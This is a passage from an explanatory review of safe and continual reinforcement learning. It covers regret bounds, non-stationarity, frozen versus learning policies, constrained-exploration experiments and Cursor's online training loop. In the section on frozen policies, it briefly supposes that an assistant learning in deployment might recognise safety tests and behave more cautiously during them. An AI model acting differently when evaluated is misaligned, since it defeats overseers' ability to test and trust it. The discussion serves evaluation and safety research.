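Suppose one number, such as the distance to the nearest pedestrian, describes each situation, and the system runs for a million steps. Leaving out constants and logarithms, with L = 1, the system asks about 32,000 questions and makes about 32 mistakes. Each mistake adds at most 0.001 to the probability of disaster, so the total is about 3% above the mentor's own risk. Because one disaster could cost all the remaining reward, regret could be about 3% of a million, or 32,000. With n numbers per situation,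 both the share of steps spent asking and the average regret per step shrink at about

T^(−1/(2n+2))

The next table uses this expression to show how often the system asks.

| Numbers describing each situation | Steps spent asking, out of 1 million | Steps spent asking, out of 1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 10% | 3% |
| 5 | 32% | 18% |
| 10 | 53% | 39% |

If each answer takes a minute, the mentor spends about 530 hours answering questions over a million steps when one number describes each situation, and about 8,900 hours when ten numbers do. The system becomes self-sufficient, but very slowly unless its situations are simple. Plaut and colleagues expect that starting with recorded examples could considerably reduce the number of questions.

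These theorems also measure regret relative to the mentor, so a system with a mediocre mentor may do no better than mediocre. Plaut and colleagues describe a 2019 result by Kosoy in which a system with finitely many states approaches the best policy even with a flawed mentor, provided the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes picks the best one. Their own algorithm needs a perfect measure of how similar two situations are, and they acknowledge that reliably detecting unfamiliar situations is a major open problem. They don't consider the algorithm ready for practical use.

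### Paying again after every change

Even if a system can recover from every mistake, what it learned last month may no longer be true. The web shop's best page in December may be its worst in January. With four alternatives and a baseline to protect, the earlier estimate of regret was about 2,080 over a million rounds, of which the constraint accounted for only 80. If customers' tastes change completely every 10,000 rounds and the shop notices at once, it has to learn from scratch 100 times, with a regret of about 280 each time. The total is then 28,000, of which the constraint accounts for 8,000. This also assumes that the old page remains an acceptable baseline.

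Changes that leave the best action in place matter less. Abbasi-Yadkori, György and Lazić (2022), in *A New Look at Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits*, describe a method with no constraint whose regret, apart from logarithms, is at most about

√(K·T·(S + 1))

where S is the number of times the best action changes. The method doesn't need to know S in advance. With five designs and a million visitors, this comes to about 2,200 if the best design never changes and 22,000 if it changes 99 times.

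The system also has to detect changes, and checking for them loses some sales even when nothing has changed. Suppose a design that sells 0.1 less per visitor than the current best might become the best one, and that a single trial would reveal it. If the shop shows that design to one visitor in 1,000, it loses about 100 over a million visitors and notices an improvement after about 1,000 visitors. If it shows the design only 14 times over the same million, it loses 1.4 but may take about 70,000 visitors to notice.

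*Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits* (2026) proves that if a system's regret in an unchanging world grows only as a power of log T, some single change will make its regret grow faster than about √T. A rule that permanently bans an action after poor early results prevents even occasional checks on whether the action has improved, so the rule may do little harm when the operator adopts it but a lot two years later.

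The checks are unnecessary if all actions change together, because the shop would notice the change from the page it was already showing and could start exploring again. *Finite-time Analysis of Globally Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) describes a method that works this way and adds no regret in a stable world, whereas the checks in most methods for changing environments add regret of about √T.

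The system must also stop relying on old data after a change, for example by using only the last w rounds. *Online Learning with Costly Features in Non-stationary Environments* (2023) analyses such a method and finds that each change adds regret of up to about w, because outdated results stay in the window for w rounds. With a shorter window, the system recovers faster but has less data to learn from while conditions are stable.

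Limits on updates can make recovery even slower. If the shop could change a page's share of visitors by at most a fifth of its current value per update, and page B were the better page for only five updates, page B's share would rise from 10% to about 25% before tastes changed again.

### When slow adaptation is the hazard

A car that merges safely in light traffic may cause a collision on the day traffic becomes heavy, before it has had time to learn. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, argues that safety therefore depends on whether a system can adapt as fast as its surroundings change. The method uses a model that summarises recent conditions as a point in an abstract space and predicts where that point will be a short time later. It then calculates

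ρ = A / C

where A is the distance between the two points and C is a limit based on the changes from which the system recovered quickly in training. When ρ is above 1, the method treats the coming change as too fast for ordinary learning.

Tomashevskiy derives a bound on the probability of an unsafe event after a change:

P(unsafe) ≤ α + L·δ

Here α is the risk under the old conditions, δ is the size of the change, and L measures how sensitive safety is to that change. The bound assumes that risk varies smoothly with conditions. It allows risk to rise with the size of the change but doesn't prove that risk must rise.

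When ρ exceeds 1, the method adds a penalty for risky actions to the reward and tightens a shield that replaces such actions with safer ones. Tomashevskiy tested both measures in a simulation of cars merging onto a motorway, where traffic density, speed, aggressiveness and sensor noise kept changing. The table gives the percentage of steps with a safety violation, averaged over ten runs.

| Method | First 1,000 steps after a change | Worst stretch of 1,000 steps | Steps 3,000 to 5,000 after a change |
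|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning | 6.9% | 8.4% | 7.0% |
| Penalty only | 5.6% | 4.2% | 6.0% |
| Shield only | 5.1% | 3.4% | 3.1% |
| Penalty and shield | 4.4% | 5.4% | 4.0% |

The combined method reduced violations soon after a change by about a third, but the shield alone did better on the other two measures. Traffic had a 50% chance of changing at every step, so each period of "first 1,000 steps" contained hundreds of further changes. The experiment shows that the method helps in constantly changing traffic, but it doesn't show how well a car recovers from a single change.

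Tomashevskiy doesn't fully report how well the cars performed their task, so we don't know how much useful learning was lost. A car that slowed down whenever it expected a change might have few violations but take much longer to merge. If slow adaptation is dangerous, an operator can speed up learning or restrict what the system does until it has caught up. Tomashevskiy's method mostly restricts the system and doesn't make it learn any faster.

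### Whether a frozen policy is safer

Freezing a system's policy prevents it from learning anything harmful, but also from adapting. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, argue that many systems should never stop learning after release. Their argument applies to systems that lack the capacity, time or data to find the best policy but still receive a trustworthy measure of their performance in use. A program that plays checkers perfectly has no need to keep learning, but they think a ride-sharing service does because it will always face new situations.

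They list four reasons why conditions change after release:

- The system's own actions change its surroundings, as when a recommendation alters what a user likes.
- Outside conditions change with the seasons, the market or the wear on a machine.
- Operators and regulators change what they want from the system.
- Situations arise that never came up in training.

Behdin and colleagues illustrate the second reason with a simulated motor that learns to hold a rod upright while rust makes the joint stiffer. Every 30,000 steps, they saved a copy of the policy and ran it without further learning. Without rust, the later copies did as well as the system that kept learning. With rust, the frozen copies failed as the joint stiffened, because they had never learned to push hard enough. The pattern held across 30 runs, although the researchers note that tuning the learning rate might narrow the gap.

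They also conclude from this that a fixed policy is no safer in the long run, because it will either degrade dangerously or need people to intervene, which has risks of its own. They add that a system that keeps learning could adjust to new safety rules without being retrained from scratch.

The evidence that learning in deployment improves performance is stronger than the evidence that it improves safety. No action in the pendulum test did permanent damage, so the learner could recover from its mistakes. Mistakes also do little harm in the commercial examples that Behdin and colleagues give, where the system might match a driver poorly or make a bad code suggestion. Lyft's system for matching drivers with passengers learned from live results and brought in more than $30 million a year in extra revenue, and the coding tool Cursor Tab made 21% fewer suggestions while users accepted 28% more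 of them. Behdin and colleagues also cite research on safe exploration, including Moldovan and Abbeel's paper, as a sign that safety requires adaptation. But that paper is about making exploration less dangerous and doesn't compare a learning system with a frozen one.

The main safety argument for a frozen policy is that evaluators can test exactly what people will use. As the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative explains, a test of a frozen model's ability to help with a cyberattack remains valid until the developer releases a new version. A coding assistant that learns from its users could pick up more about attacks from security researchers with legitimate questions, and the original test would no longer reflect what it can do. The assistant might also learn to recognise the style of a safety test and behave more cautiously during tests.

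Continuous testing doesn't fully solve this, because the system may learn from the tests. Harm is also harder to trace, since the cause could be the original training, later learning or both. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests keeping detailed logs of what a model learns in use and storing its safety behaviour in separate components that don't change, though it considers neither idea fully developed.

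But a safety test measures a policy under particular conditions, and those conditions keep changing even when the policy is frozen. In Tomashevskiy's formula, a frozen car has the same policy a year after the test, but δ may have grown a great deal. Freezing still helps evaluators, because they can rerun the same policy under the new conditions and see exactly where it fails. With a learning system, they would have to work out how much of any change in the results came from changes in the traffic and how much from changes in the car.

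The balance therefore depends on how quickly conditions change and how much harm a mistake does. A surgical robot in a stable operating theatre has little to gain from experimenting on patients, and one bad experiment could be fatal. A news recommender may be out of date within days, and it can correct most poor recommendations the next morning. The hardest case is a system whose surroundings change quickly and whose mistakes are permanent. Freezing that system is unsafe, and so is letting it learn freely, so the operator may have to restrict what it does or put a person in charge until someone has tested an update.

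Many operators already combine the two approaches by retraining a frozen policy periodically. Behdin and colleagues accept that this counts as continual learning if the system itself decides when to retrain. They object to leaving the timing to people, who may notice a decline late or not at all. An operator could partly meet that objection by triggering retraining automatically when performance drops, while still testing each new version before release. The policy would then be out of date only for as long as detection, retraining and testing take.

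## What experiments in simulation and on robots show

The theorems mostly describe worst cases, and a real robot may lose much less than they allow. Researchers can measure the loss directly by training one learner with a constraint and another without it, then checking whether the constrained learner reaches the same performance and how many more trials it needs. Most published experiments instead compare constrained methods with each other. Comparing scores can also mislead, because an unconstrained learner can score higher just by ignoring the limit.

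### How Safety Gym scores reward and cost

Safety Gym, which OpenAI released in 2019, is a widely used set of simulated tasks for this research. In its goal task, a robot drives to a marked spot while avoiding obstacles. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, give the reward at step t as

rₜ = (dₜ₋₁ − dₜ) + bonus

where dₜ is the distance to the goal and the bonus is 1 if that distance is 0.3 or less. A new goal appears once the robot reaches the old one. Separately, the robot gets a cost of 1 for any step in which it enters a hazard zone, hits a vase or sends a vase moving too fast. The constraint limits the total cost per run, averaged over many runs.

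The reward does not depend on the cost. Suppose each new goal is 3.3 units away. The straight route takes 100 steps, 20 of them in a hazard zone, and a safe detour takes 125. Both routes earn 3 for progress, because a robot that loses reward by moving away from the goal regains it by moving back. A bonus of 1 brings the total for each goal to 4.

| Route | Goals reached in 1,000 steps | Reward | Cost |
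|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 10 | 40 | 200 |
| Detour | 8 | 32 | 0 |

Suppose the best possible score on a task is 40 for an unconstrained robot and 32 for one that must avoid hazards. A robot that scores 32 while avoiding hazards has learned the task perfectly. The 8-point gap comes from obeying the rule during use, however the robot was trained. To test whether the rule also hinders learning, researchers have to keep the final limit the same and change only the limit during training.

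### Loosening the limit early in training

Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2024) ran this comparison in *Relaxed Exploration Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. They start with a small grid where a robot must cross five squares of cold river to reach its goal, and may spend at most five steps in the water. They tested two standard algorithms, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian. CPO limits the size of each update and keeps the predicted number of steps in the water within the limit, while PPO-Lagrangian subtracts an adjustable penalty for those steps from the reward. Both learned to stay at the starting point. A robot that wanders into the river at random will usually spend more than five steps there, so it probably learns to avoid water before it finds the far bank.

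Shperberg and colleagues' remedy is to begin with a loose limit and tighten it. In the simplest version, the limit falls in a straight line:

limit = p·d + (1 − p)·d₀

Here p is the share of training completed, d₀ is the starting limit and d is the final one. Another version lowers the limit only after the robot's reward and cost have levelled off within the current one. Both algorithms learned to cross the river with the straight-line schedule and with each of two curved schedules that were also fixed in advance.

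They then trained a simulated car on crowded versions of three Safety Gym tasks for 10 million steps, applying the full limit over the last 500,000. The table shows how much higher the final return (total reward per run) was than when the full limit applied throughout.

| How the limit tightened | Gain over PPO-Lagrangian | Gain over CPO |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential curve | 10–300% | 3–30% |
| Straight line | 20–600% | 5–60% |
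| Cosine curve | 20–400% | 10–40% |
| When the robot was ready | 40–900% | 15–80% |

The PPO-Lagrangian results are the better evidence, because those policies met the final limit with or without the early loosening, while CPO often broke it in both cases. A 900% gain means ten times the return, which may partly reflect how little the strict version had learned on that task. The strict learner was still behind after the same number of steps, but the experiment doesn't show whether it would eventually have caught up.

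ESB-CPO, a variant of CPO, is based on the same reasoning. Because full enforcement slowed exploration, it provides an extra safety budget early in training and then gradually withdraws it.

Loosening the limit can also backfire. In a second river grid, the robot was allowed only one step in the water, but a dry path led around it. Both algorithms found the dry path when the full limit applied from the start. Under the three fixed schedules, the robot learned to wade across while the limit was loose and kept doing so after it tightened. Only the schedule that waited for the robot before tightening the limit avoided this.

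A looser limit also means more harm during training. Shperberg and colleagues give the example of rescue workers who must finish a job in freezing water within three minutes. If the workers practised with a limit that fell steadily from 15 minutes to three, the average limit would be nine minutes, three times the final one. That would be safe in a warm pool or a simulator, but not in freezing water.

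### Searching for information within the limit

Neither CPO nor PPO-Lagrangian explores specifically to learn which actions are safe, so the gains from loosening the limit may partly reflect poor exploration. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) was an early attempt to improve exploration without loosening the limit. It trains a safety critic, a network that estimates how dangerous an action is, to err on the side of caution. As, Sukhija and colleagues write in *ACTSAFE* (2024) that this earlier method limits the probability that an update will produce a policy that breaks the constraint.

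ActSafe, As and colleagues' own method, adds a search for information. It learns a model that predicts the effects of the robot's actions and how uncertain each prediction is. At first it ignores reward and follows the policy with the most uncertain predictions among those it can show to be safe, as the reward-free method SWEET described earlier does. This enlarges the set of policies it can show to be safe. After a fixed number of runs, ActSafe switches to earning reward.

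In simulations of a pendulum and of a pole balanced on a cart, ActSafe broke no limits during ten exploratory runs. It ended with a lower reward than two less cautious versions, which As and colleagues attribute to its caution. On Safety Gym tasks where the robot worked from camera images, it scored slightly lower than LAMBDA, an earlier method that doesn't deliberately expand the safe set, but showed much less unsafe behavior.

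The result was different when reward was hard to find. On three tasks that gave no reward for partial progress, ActSafe did much better than a version that pursued reward from the start. On a similar cart-and-pole task, it also beat a learner that began by moving at random, even though that learner was free to break the safety limit and sometimes did.

A system with a separate exploration phase needs a rule for when to stop exploring. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, simulated a rover on a 40 × 40 grid of Martian terrain, one-sixth of it too steep. An earlier method stopped expanding its safe set once the best route it had found led back into territory already shown to be safe. Its average reward was 0.567, with one violation. Murali and colleagues' method kept expanding and averaged 0.981, with no violations. They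 report that their method certified 1,979 locations as safe and the earlier one 674, but the grid has only 1,600 squares, so the rewards are a better guide. On a smaller artificial grid, the two methods reached similar rewards. The new method needs more trials because it expands its safe set more cautiously, but it took less than half the computing time on the Martian terrain.

### SOOPER: falling back on a safe policy

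Wendl and colleagues' method, SOOPER, has no separate exploration phase. It needs a baseline policy that is safe but may perform poorly. At each step, the policy being trained proposes an action, and the robot takes it only if

(cost so far) + γᵗ·Q(sₜ, aₜ) < d

Otherwise the baseline policy chooses the action. Here d is the cost limit for the run, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that gives later costs less weight. Q is a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if the robot takes the proposed action and then follows the baseline policy. It includes an added penalty for each step at which the robot's model is uncertain.

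Suppose the limit is 10 and a delivery robot has already used 4. It proposes a shortcut past a row of parked bicycles. The model predicts a further cost of 4, and the surcharge adds 3. The total is 11, so the baseline policy takes over. After more runs nearby, the surcharge falls to 1 and the total to 9, so the robot can take the shortcut under the same limit.

SOOPER does most of its risky trial and error in simulation, where a crash harms nothing. It trains its policy inside a model learned from real runs. A simulated run ends as soon as the safety rule would have handed control to the baseline policy, and the last reward is a low estimate of what the baseline policy would earn from that point. The policy therefore learns to avoid triggering the rule whenever it can safely earn more by continuing. It also earns a bonus for visiting places where the model is uncertain, so it searches for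 reward and for safe options at the same time.

Under certain assumptions, Wendl and colleagues prove that with high probability the expected cost stays within the limit in every run, and that regret over N runs is at most about

Γ^(7/2)·√N

where Γ measures how much there is to learn about the environment. If Γ grows slowly, the average regret per run shrinks towards zero. The bound is loose for complicated environments, since doubling Γ multiplies it by about 11. But it covers reward lost during training, whereas ActSafe's guarantee concerns only the policy at the end.

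### SOOPER's results

Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks, including a walking humanoid and a race car. They trained each baseline policy in a simulation with slightly wrong physics, then continued training with the correct physics. SOOPER kept within the limit on all five tasks and did at least as well as every other method that kept within it, though some methods that broke the limit may have scored higher. The learning curves also show the baseline policy taking over less and less often.

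Another test separates the effect of the safety rule from the effect of a good starting point. Wendl and colleagues made the goal in a Safety Gym task harder to find by halving its radius, and allowed 200 training runs.

| Policy at the start of training | What the robot did when the safety rule applied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the larger goal | Followed that same policy | Learned fastest |
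| Trained on the larger goal | Braked | Stayed safe but learned more slowly |
| Untrained | Followed the policy for the larger goal | Did not learn the task |
| Untrained | Braked | Did not learn the task |

The starting policy made the biggest difference, but the fallback mattered too. Falling back on a reasonable policy keeps the robot moving towards the goal, whereas braking is safe but makes no progress. When Wendl and colleagues kept the safety rule but replaced SOOPER's training with a standard constrained algorithm, the robot learned more slowly and ended with a lower return. Slow learning under a safety rule may therefore be due to the training method rather than the rule.

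The starting policy could be quite cautious without lasting harm to performance. On a harder version of the task, SOOPER reached the best performance from each of three starting policies that differed in caution and initial return. Increasing the penalty for uncertainty made the robot safer and reduced its performance only slightly.

Wendl and colleagues also trained a real remote-controlled race car that makes 60 decisions per second and has to steer around three tyres to reach its goal. Across five repetitions, the car ended with about twice the reward of the baseline policy, which came from a simulator, and on average it stayed within the safety limit throughout. They didn't train an unconstrained car for comparison, so the experiment doesn't show how many extra trials the safety rule required.

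### Checking several models at once

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a direct test. Its method, SBSRL, keeps several models of the environment that all fit the data and accepts a policy only if it meets the limit in every model. From the accepted policies expected to yield a minimum amount of new information, it picks the one with the highest predicted reward. If the most rewarding accepted policy already meets that minimum, SBSRL does no extra exploration. On the pendulum task, it found a near-best policy sooner than two versions of ActSafe that only explored for their first three or five runs.

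For the more direct comparison, Vignola and colleagues used a version that checks only the average of the models' predictions. It has the same starting data and training method as the stricter version, but it can accept a policy even if one model predicts it would be unsafe. Over 25 runs on each of five simulated tasks, the two versions earned similar rewards, but only the stricter one consistently met the limit. Using more models for extra caution kept the robot further from the limit but slightly lowered its reward.

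They repeated the comparison on a real race car three times, with 75 runs each time. SBSRL improved on the starting policy's reward and kept the energy lost in collisions within the limit of 15, while the weaker version lost more energy. That limit allowed the car to brush against the tyres. SBSRL's safety theorem does not cover the neural networks used on the car, so the evidence for its safety there is experimental. The theory also guarantees a near-best policy only among those the system can reach through a continuous series of safe ones, so a gap in the safe set can still keep it from reaching a better policy.

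### Limiting exploration without a safe starting policy

COX-Q, which Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026) describe in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, starts without a safe policy. It explores by shifting each action in a direction that might earn more reward. While the predicted cost is below the limit, the size of the shift is

min(η, (d − Q)/s)

where η is the largest shift allowed, Q is the predicted cost without a shift and s is the predicted rise in cost per unit of shift. If d = 10, Q = 8 and s = 4, the shift can be at most 0.5. Once the predicted cost exceeds the limit, COX-Q looks for a direction that would raise reward without raising cost.

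In a driving simulator, Li and colleagues compared it with ORAC, a method that explores optimistically but doesn't limit the cost of exploration. Both methods estimated reward and cost the same way. After 512,000 training steps, each car drove 2,000 test runs.

| Scenario | Unsafe events in training, ORAC | Unsafe events in training, COX-Q | Test collisions, ORAC | Test collisions, COX-Q | Test timeouts, ORAC | Test timeouts, COX-Q |
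|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | 3,215 | 1,665 | 97 | 99 | 887 | 0 |
| Intersection | 3,589 | 1,123 | 18 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| T-junction | 3,837 | 1,794 | 28 | 21 | 86 | 5 |

COX-Q had 48% to 69% fewer crashes and off-road accidents in training, yet in the tests it drove about as safely or more safely and reached its destination in time far more often. Limiting exploration seems to have helped. However, Li and colleagues trained each method only once on this benchmark, so some of the differences may be due to chance. More than 1,000 accidents per scenario would also be unacceptable on a real road.

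On Safety Gym-style navigation tasks, COX-Q exceeded its cost limit early in training because collisions were rare and it underestimated their cost. Restricting exploration made little difference on these tasks. A limit on predicted cost can protect people only if the predictions are good, and a system that starts with no data can't predict well at first.

### The results side by side

These papers mostly show learning speed as curves, so the table gives training length instead of the number of trials needed to reach a given return.

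| Method and test | Prior knowledge supplied | Violations during training | Length of training | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit tightened when the robot was ready, Safety Gym | None, but violations had to be acceptable | Yes, by design | 10 million steps | 40–900% above strict PPO-Lagrangian |
| ActSafe, Safety Gym with camera | 200,000 steps without a safety penalty | Far fewer than with rival methods | Over 4 million steps | Slightly below LAMBDA |
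| SOOPER, real race car | Policy trained in a simulator | Average cost within the limit | Five repetitions | About twice the starting policy's reward |
| SBSRL, real race car | 25,000 recorded steps | Average cost within the limit | 75 runs, three repetitions | Above the starting policy's reward |
| COX-Q, simulated overtaking | None | 1,665 unsafe events | 512,000 steps | About as many collisions as ORAC, no timeouts |

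Both methods that stayed within their limits on real cars started with substantial knowledge, while COX-Q started with none and had many accidents. The large benefit from loosening the limit appeared with algorithms that had neither a safe starting policy nor a deliberate way of exploring. A strict limit may therefore hinder learning mainly when the learner knows little at the start and explores poorly.

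### What the starting knowledge costs

None of these comparisons fully accounts for the resources used to build the simulator, collect the recorded data or produce the safe starting policy. In one of SOOPER's Safety Gym tests, the baseline policy came from 2 million recorded steps. If a run lasts 1,000 steps, that equals 2,000 runs, ten times the 200 that Wendl and colleagues allowed in the test with the smaller goal.

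Some of the harm may also have happened before the limit applied. ActSafe's 200,000 warm-up steps carried no penalty for unsafe behaviour. If the robot spent 5% of them in hazard zones, that would be 10,000 unsafe steps. ActSafe suggests that a robot could collect the warm-up data under supervision, which would reduce the harm but add to the expense. In their simulated tests, Vignola and colleagues also allowed the starting data to come from a possibly unsafe policy.

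Wendl and colleagues repeated their experiment on the real race car with a baseline policy learned from 25,000 recorded steps, or roughly ten minutes of driving. They still relied on the simulator, because the policy that drove the car to collect this data came from it. A team without a simulator would have needed another safe way to drive the car, such as a human driver.

Giving every method the same starting data makes a comparison between them fair, but it doesn't show the overall cost of safety. To find that, an operator would need to compare the total cost of the constrained learner, including preparation, with that of an unconstrained learner that starts from nothing, including its crashes. The result depends on how often the operator can reuse the preparation. A company with 1,000 identical delivery robots can spread the cost of one simulator across all of them, while a laboratory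 with a single unusual robot has to spend the full amount on that robot.

The race-car experiments also relied on people to put the car back at the start after each run. Both teams describe learning without such resets as an unsolved problem. A delivery robot stuck on a customer's stairs can't simply begin the next run, so the number of trials in these papers is a poor guide to the staff time training would take outside a laboratory.

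## What is lost when updates are held back and released in batches

An operator can let a system explore freely but update it just once per batch, so that it has to wait to use what it learns. In simple problems, a few well-timed updates work almost as well as constant updating. Cursor nevertheless built a process that could update its coding model several times a day.

### Choosing when to update

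*Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* (Gao, Han and colleagues, 2019) studies a system that divides its T rounds into M batches. Clinical trials often work this way, because doctors treat patients in groups and use each group's results to plan the next. In every batch but the last, the system tries all remaining actions equally often, then drops any whose average reward is clearly below the best. In the last batch, it uses only the action with the best average so far.

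The loss depends heavily on when the updates come. Suppose one of the web shop's designs earns Δ less per visitor than the best one. The system needs about 1/Δ² visitors to detect a gap of that size. If the design survives the update after visitor tₘ₋₁, then Δ is probably no more than about 1/√tₘ₋₁. The shop can't drop the design until the next update, after visitor tₘ, and by then it has lost at most about

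tₘ/√tₘ₋₁

In the first batch the system knows nothing, so the loss could be as large as t₁. Gao and colleagues choose the update times so that all these possible losses equal the same number, a:

t₁ = a and tₘ = a·√tₘ₋₁

The batches therefore end at a, a^(3/2), a^(7/4) and so on, up to a^(2−2^(1−M)). The last batch has to end at T, which gives

a = T^(1/(2−2^(1−M)))

Regret is at most about a·√K for K actions, leaving out constants and logarithms. The table gives a for a million rounds.

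| Batches | Rounds after which the system updates | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 2,700 and 139,000 | 2,700 |
| 5 | 1,250, 44,000, 263,000 and 640,000 | 1,250 |
| Constant updating | Every round | 1,000 |

With 10,000 visitors a day, the shop would make its first update after three hours (1,250 visitors) and the others on days 5, 27 and 65. Five equal batches would be much worse, because the first update would come only after 20 days. The shop would need 800 equal batches to make its first update after three hours.

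Compared with constant updating, M batches multiply the bound by

T^(1/(2(2^M − 1)))

Each extra batch roughly halves the exponent. Five batches keep this factor at 1.25 over a million rounds, and six do the same over a trillion. The number of batches needed therefore grows only as log log T, where T is the number of rounds.

Gao and colleagues prove that no schedule fixed in advance can do better in the worst case, apart from logarithmic factors. Letting the system choose each update time from its results reduces the worst-case loss by at most a factor of M², where M is the number of batches, so the operator can set the dates beforehand. In a simulation with three actions and 50,000 rounds, learning in four batches performed nearly as well as a standard algorithm that updated after every round.

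A few updates are less likely to be enough when one action is clearly the best. In that case, regret under constant updating grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, T. Matching that rate takes about log T batches, or roughly 14 for a million rounds. With fewer batches, the system may gather enough evidence against a bad action soon after an update but have to keep using it until the next one. If each update comes after ten times as many total rounds as the one before, the system may use the bad action about ten times longer than necessary.

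### What the operator has to know in advance

This schedule requires the operator to know roughly how long the system will run, but not how much the designs differ. Timing is harder when the best action varies from person to person. Jiang and Ma (2025), in *The Adaptivity Barrier in Batched Nonparametric Bandits*, consider two actions whose average rewards change smoothly with a visitor's characteristics. A margin parameter α describes how rarely the two actions are nearly tied:

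P(0 < |difference in average reward| ≤ δ) ≤ D·δ^α

for every small δ, where D is a constant. If α is large, near-ties are rare, so a short first batch is enough and a long one wastes sales. If α is close to zero, near-ties may be common and the system needs more data before it chooses.

A system that updates constantly can adapt to an unknown α without increasing its regret, apart from constants and logarithms. A system with few batches has to choose the length of its first batch before it has any data. Jiang and Ma prove that not knowing α then multiplies its regret by a power of T. With two batches, one measurement per visitor and rewards that change at most in proportion to changes in that measurement, their formula gives an exponent of 0.24. Over a million rounds, this multiplies regret by about 28, ignoring constants and logarithms.

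The power shrinks quickly as the number of batches grows, and the penalty disappears, apart from logarithmic factors, once that number reaches a multiple of log log T. An operator who knows little about the users can therefore avoid most of the penalty by allowing a few more updates.

### Reacting to users between updates

Retraining is often the slow part of running a learning system, because engineers may have to combine logs, run privacy checks and have someone validate the result. Yu and Oh (2026) point out in *Practical and Optimal Algorithm for Linear Contextual Bandits with Rare Parameter Updates* that a system with limited retraining can still respond to the people who arrive between updates.

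Many earlier algorithms fix a plan at the start of each batch and ignore which visitors have already come. Yu and Oh's algorithm, BLCE, updates its reward estimates only about log log T times, but between updates it tracks which kinds of visitors and actions it has already tested. This tracking needs no sales data, and it allows BLCE to test the combinations whose rewards are most uncertain.

When reward is a weighted sum of d known features, BLCE's regret is the best possible up to logarithmic factors. Its computing time grows with d², compared with d⁴ for an earlier method that updates equally rarely. With 20 features, that is a factor of about 400. An evaluator who tested the system at the start of a batch would also have to test how its choices change as visitors arrive.

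### What the theorems assume

All three papers assume that each round's reward is an independent draw with limited noise. Gao and colleagues assume the noise follows a bell curve and note that the results extend to other noise in which extreme values are rare. A shop that earned most of its profit from a few enormous orders might need longer batches. The reward must also measure what the operator wants, at least on average.

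The schedule assumes that the average rewards never change. The last of the five batches covers 360,000 visitors, or 36 days. If the chosen design's average reward fell 0.1 below another's just after the final update, the shop would lose 36,000 by the end, almost 30 times the figure in the table. A system that updated constantly could respond if it also discarded old data. In a changing market, an operator therefore needs updates at regular intervals as well as the early ones.

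Batching also requires results to arrive by the end of each batch. If customers had a week to return their purchases, the shop couldn't make a well-informed update after three hours. A system that updated constantly would have to wait for the same returns, so holding updates back loses less when feedback is slow.

The bandit results also ignore how one action affects later ones. Suppose that only one of the four exits at each of the delivery robot's ten junctions is correct, and that a wrong turn ends the run. A robot choosing at random completes the route about once in a million runs, but in a batch of 1,000 runs it will almost certainly find the way past the first four junctions. If it then updates, it can go straight to the fifth junction and explore from there. Three batches of 1,000 runs would probably reveal the whole route, whereas a single batch would need about a million runs.

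Researchers call a method deployment-efficient if it needs few new policies to learn a task. If a robot's updates are held back, it may have to wait for each one to be released before it can gather the data for the next. The same delay affects language models, which improve through many small steps rather than through a choice from a fixed list of designs.

### Cursor's five-hour loop

Cursor's Composer is a language model that writes and edits code. SpaceX acquired Cursor in August 2026, according to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026). Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* that the new name appeared at the end of November. Cursor's staff described Composer's training process before the name change, and the process may have changed since.

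Each cycle starts with billions of tokens (word fragments) from users' sessions with the current version. Software turns the users' responses into rewards, and training adjusts all the model's weights. Cursor then runs automatic tests on the new version and releases it if they show no significant decline. A cycle takes about five hours, according to Jackson and colleagues.

Cursor reports three gains for Composer 1.5 from A/B tests, which compare versions on different groups of users. The model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and responses came 10.3% faster. These figures show that learning from users helped, but not that updating every five hours worked better than updating every week, because Cursor did not report that comparison.

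Most of Composer's ability also came from training before release. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, research lead for Composer 2, says a model must already be good before it can learn from users, since people won't use a bad one. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), by the Cursor Research Team, reports that Composer 2 scored 61.3% on Cursor's own benchmark, compared with 44.2% for Composer 1.5. The improvement came from further training on code and practice on simulated tasks. If Cursor had held back its live updates, it would still have had this larger source of improvement.

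### Why Cursor wanted fresh data

Cursor first used this approach for Tab, a smaller model that suggests a programmer's next edit. Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day, and each cycle of releasing a version and collecting data took 1.5 to 2 hours. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the hurry with a standard result, the policy gradient theorem:

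∇J = E[R(s, a)·∇ln π(a | s)]

Here s is the state of the user's code, a is a suggestion, R is its reward, and π is the model's policy. ∇J is the direction in which to change the weights to raise the average reward. The average E must be over suggestions from the current model. After an update, the old suggestions come from a different policy, so the formula no longer applies to them directly.

The web shop doesn't have this problem, because a design's purchase rate is equally informative whichever policy showed it to visitors. Developers can correct a language model's old data by giving each response more or less weight, but the correction may be very noisy. If the old model gave a response once in 1,000 times and the new one gives it once in ten, each old example of that response counts 100 times. Limiting the size of each update reduces this noise by keeping the two models similar.

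Data is fresh if it comes from the current model, however many hours have passed. Cursor could have kept each version in use for a week and made one update from all the data collected, instead of about 34 updates. With 34 times as much data per update, the noise in the estimated direction would fall by a factor of about six, which would allow a somewhat larger step. Even so, one step probably couldn't replace 34, because each step changes which responses the model gives and therefore what it can learn next.

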